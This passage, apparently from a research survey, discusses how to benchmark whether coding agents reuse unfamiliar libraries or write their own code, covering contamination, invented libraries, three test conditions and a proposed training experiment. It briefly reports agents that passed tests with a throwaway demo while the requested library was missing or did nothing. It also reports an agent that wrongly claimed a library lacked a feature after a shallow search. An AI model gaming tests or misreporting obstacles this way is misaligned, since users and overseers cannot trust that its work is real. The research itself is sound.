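A benchmark built on a new release stops measuring use of unseen interfaces once models have trained on that release. Zan and colleagues also wrote 50 tasks for TorchData, which came out after CodeGen's training data ended. Zhang and colleagues point out that most modern models have training cutoffs well after TorchData's release in December 2021, so they built their own tasks on ndonnx and numba-cuda, using versions from December 2025 and February 2026. On the numba-cuda tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30% at the first attempt without descriptions of the required functions and 39% with them. Newer models may have trained on both libraries.

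One solution is a procedure that researchers can repeat after each training cutoff, such as the one *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes for Rust. It started with the 100 most downloaded packages that had released a significant new version in the previous six months. A coding agent picked out those whose public interface had changed and wrote small projects that needed the changed parts. After a manual check, 30 projects remained. However, a new version usually keeps most of the old interface, so much of the library is not new to the model.

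Researchers also need to check that the new version matters to the task. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a benchmark, VersionExec, that runs each program with an old and a new version of the library and drops any task where a model's solution passed with both. But a program that doesn't call the library would also pass with both, so the filter tends to remove tasks that a model can solve with its own code. That is reasonable for testing whether models can use the library, but it would ruin a test of whether they choose to.

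The most detailed recent scores come from Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, who covered 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared stable functions, which were the same in every version, with evolving ones, which a release had added, removed or changed. The models had to choose the right function and recall its arguments, without tools or extended reasoning:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
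|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Scores on evolving functions were lowest for the latest versions. When the models had to complete a real call, describing the function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but stating the library version didn't help. Models that chose the wrong function tended to use common ones that exist in most versions, which fits the familiarity view. This also suggests that an agent may not notice its mistake, because a call to an older function often runs without an error, so the agent has no reason to open the documentation.

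These functions are not truly unseen, and some of the tasks came from public repositories that the models may have trained on. Cipollone and colleagues argue that memorisation would have produced equal scores across versions, but scores fell for newer ones. This argument is weak because older versions have had more time to appear in public code, so models may have memorised more code that uses them. Benchmarks such as *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) are even weaker tests of unseen interfaces, because models write code for a specific and often older version.

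### Private and little-known libraries

Private libraries offer the most realistic tasks. In their later paper, Zan and colleagues used "private" to mean that the model hadn't seen the library in pretraining. But a model may have seen a company's private code, since the coding sessions that DeepSeek turns into training tasks could include private modules. Outside researchers also can't repeat a test that depends on code they aren't allowed to read.

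Little-known public projects are a common substitute. Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *Long Code Arena*, collected 150 example programs that came with 62 Python libraries. Each program used at least ten functions or classes found only in its own library. GPT-4 turned the programs into written instructions, and the researchers edited these to reduce hints about which functions to call. A model then had to write the program from the instructions. The main measure of library use was

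`API recall = library-specific names shared with the original program / all such names in the original`

GPT-4 reached 37%, and open models without access to the library reached 7% to 11%. Giving the models the 20 function and class names that best matched the instructions added 3 to 6 percentage points for every model except GPT-4.

Recall may be low because the model didn't know the functions, used other suitable functions from the same library, or wrote its own code. Bogomolov and colleagues scored the text of the programs without running them, so we can't tell a working reimplementation from a failed attempt. The libraries were also public projects with at least 1,000 commits each, so GPT-4 had probably seen some of them.

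### Invented libraries

Invented libraries give the researcher the most control, and models can now produce them in large numbers. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 64 imaginary apps with 10,472 functions in total. Agents had to list the available apps and functions and read their documentation before calling them, much as they would with an unfamiliar library. But the functions of an imaginary shopping app, such as searching for products and creating an order, resemble those of many real shopping apps.

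A library invented by a model can closely resemble an existing one. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write libraries in 15 areas, such as HTML parsing and traffic simulation. They specified what each library should do but left its interface open. In 11 of the 15 areas, the agents reproduced the design of an established human-written library. GPT-6 Astra's libraries exactly repeated 19% of the public names in the human-written ones. To check whether an invented library has this problem, a researcher could ask the model to use it without its documentation. If the model often guesses the right calls, the interface isn't unfamiliar to it.

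Orlanski and colleagues gave the new libraries, which agents had designed, to three cheaper models, which wrote programs for 242 problems and could read each library's files. Their programs passed an average of 84.1% to 86.6% of the tests, depending on which agent had designed the library, compared with 85.4% when they used the human-written libraries. So current agents can use a new interface about as well as an established one, at least when its documentation is available and its design is conventional.

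### Required, forbidden and free

To tell a preference from an inability, a researcher can run the same model on the same tasks in three conditions. The model must use the library in the first, can't use it in the second, and is free to choose in the third:

`required success = runs that call the library and pass / all runs in the first condition`

`forbidden success = runs that pass / all runs in the second condition`

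`library choice = runs that call the library / all runs in the third condition`

For the second condition, removing the library and any close substitutes is safer than telling the model not to use them. Orlanski and colleagues cut off agents' internet access and blocked them from substituting a human-written library.

The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Model | Required success | Forbidden success | Library choice | Interpretation |
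|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 10% | No sign of a preference |
| B | 90% | 85% | 10% | Prefers its own code |
| C | 60% | 85% | 80% | Prefers the library |

Models A and B make the same choices in the free condition, but these choices are sensible only for A. If success rates stay the same in that condition, A succeeds 82.5% of the time, compared with 60% if it always used the library. B succeeds 85.5% of the time but could reach 90% by always using the library. C loses the most, succeeding 65% of the time when it could reach 85% by always writing its own code.

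However, averages can hide a preference. Suppose A's library calls always work on half of the tasks and work 20% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. If A avoids the library on every task, it rejects the better option on the first half. Researchers should therefore compare the options task by task, or at least within groups of similar tasks. They also need many runs. With success rates of 90% and 85%, reducing the margin of error on the difference to five percentage points takes about 330 runs in each condition.

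A researcher who found that an agent chose to write its own code would also need to rule out cost before calling the choice a habit. Orlanski and colleagues came close to measuring the first two conditions by testing the same models with the human-written libraries and with no library. The models passed 85.4% of the tests with a library and 86.4% without one, so correctness gave them almost no reason to choose either. But a problem cost an average of $0.24 in model fees with the library and $0.10 without it. The programs that used a library were simpler, scoring 61.5 on a scale where 100 matches an expert's solution, compared with 46.3 for those without. An agent that wrote its own code here would save money during the session but leave more code to maintain.

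The study has no free condition, because every prompt that came with a library told the agent to use it. Adding one would be a fairly small change, since the problems, libraries and tests already exist.

### Counting real use

A program can import a library without using it for anything important. Ma and colleagues partly address this by requiring a real call edge, meaning that the parsed code calls the existing function, so an unused import or a name in a comment doesn't count.

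A search for direct calls still misses reuse through a wrapper, such as an existing function `get_price` that uses `tidepool` to store its results. Recording calls while the program runs would catch this, but only in the parts of the program that the tests run. Counting calls can also overstate reuse, since a program could call `tidepool` to create an error message and then do all the caching itself. Replacing the library's main function with a dummy, as Patel and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on that function.

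Ordinary tests don't show whether an agent used a library. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to build a library and could check their work against the tests. They passed by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo, while the requested library was missing or did nothing. For a fair test of choice, the tests should accept programs with or without the library, and a separate check should record which kind the agent wrote. Orlanski and colleagues made sure that both routes were possible by having an agent write a library-free version of each program and a set of tests on which the two versions agreed. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to exclude tasks that standard Python could solve, though some got through.

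File access is a poor guide to whether an agent used a library. With a short prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna did not open the library's files in 24% of its attempts. All of these attempts involved well-known libraries, and Luna imported the library from memory in 92% of them.

If an agent writes its own code in the free condition, the researcher should also check that it knew the library had the right function. Otherwise, the choice may reflect a failed search rather than a preference. In a sample of 150 attempts, only 22% to 38% of the agent's initial claims that a library lacked some feature came after a search for that feature. In one attempt, Luna searched a text-search library for stemming, which matches words such as "running" and "run". It displayed only the first 100 lines of results, missed the relevant ones and wrongly concluded that the library couldn't do it.

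### Prompts that hint at reuse

Orlanski and colleagues also showed how much a prompt's wording can affect reuse. All four of their prompts told Luna to use the library. The minimal one added little more than a request for short code, while the strongest told Luna to write only a thin layer on top of the library and to check every remaining line for a library call that could replace it.

| Prompt | Library names from the expert solution that Luna used | Names Luna never saw | Tests passed |
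|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55% | 36% | 85.9% |
| Low | 64% | 14% | 87.3% |
| Medium | 74% | 8% | 85.7% |
| Strongest | 78% | 5% | 84.5% |

Use of the library rose by 23 percentage points while the pass rate barely changed. Much of the rise came from Luna reading more, so the prompt affected how it searched as well as what it chose. In the free condition, a prompt that praises reuse would hide a preference for new code. But if the prompt doesn't mention the library, the agent may never find it. A reasonable compromise is to list `tidepool` among several available libraries, say where the documentation is, and give no advice about using them.

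Some of the tasks should not need the library, because documentation can act as a hint to use it. On a benchmark where the library always fits, a model that calls every library it reads about would look ideal. Zhang and colleagues gave models pages about numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, along with ordinary Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate fell from 85% to 59%. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B tried to use a graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were lower case.

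### An experiment on the training mix

These benchmarks compare finished models, which differ in too many ways to show what caused a preference. To test whether reinforcement learning on self-contained tasks is responsible, researchers would need to start with one model and change only the mix of tasks. They could train three copies with the same harness, reward and amount of compute, making 0%, 25% or 50% of each copy's tasks require a library and the rest self-contained. They would then test the original model and all three copies in the required, forbidden and free conditions, using libraries not used in training.

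The three views predict different results:

| Result in the free condition | Own-code view | Familiarity view | Effort-and-risk view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen library, 0% mix | The model chooses it less than before training, even where it works well | Choice changes little | The model chooses it less only if its own code has become relatively more reliable or cheaper |
| Unseen library, 50% mix | The model chooses it more than with the 0% mix | The model still chooses it rarely | Choice rises if the model has become better at using libraries |
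| Well-known library, 0% mix | The model chooses it less | The model still usually chooses it | Choice changes only if relative success or cost changes |

The clearest evidence would come from tasks on which two of the trained copies have the same success rates and use the same resources. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time with the library and 85% with their own code, using similar resources. If the copy with the 0% mix chooses the library 20% of the time and the copy with the 50% mix chooses it 60% of the time, the training mix has changed their preference and not just their ability. If both choose it equally often, any difference in their choices on other tasks probably reflects ability or resource use.

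For a fair comparison, the library tasks have to be impossible to pass without the library, for example because only the library can read a certain file format. In the toy model of reinforcement learning, such tasks push the language model towards libraries, while self-contained tasks have no direct effect, so a change with the 0% mix would mean that a habit or skill had spread. Some of the library tasks should leave the library unnamed, or the model may only learn to follow instructions to use one. The self-contained tasks shouldn't ban libraries. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) includes a prompt for generating training projects that do ban them, so that agents have to write the core algorithms themselves. Such projects might directly teach the model to avoid libraries, so a separate copy of the model should be trained on them.

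Even with equal computing, the copy with the 50% mix would complete fewer tasks, because reading documentation takes time. Orlanski and colleagues' agents cost more than twice as much per problem when they had a library. An extra run with equal numbers of tasks would show whether this matters. The library tasks should also cover many libraries, because with only a few, the model might memorise them without learning how to use a new one. Szot and colleagues found that, as the amount of training data grows, adding new tools helps agents more than adding tasks for the tools they already have.

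Cost is probably the main obstacle. Similar models can settle on different habits during reinforcement learning, so each mix would need several runs. Three runs for each of the three mixes would mean nine in total. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different mixes of invented tools, but they used supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning for every mix was too expensive. A cheaper version of the library experiment could also use supervised fine-tuning, but it would only show whether models copy the choices in their examples, not whether rewards for passing tests lead a model to prefer its own code.
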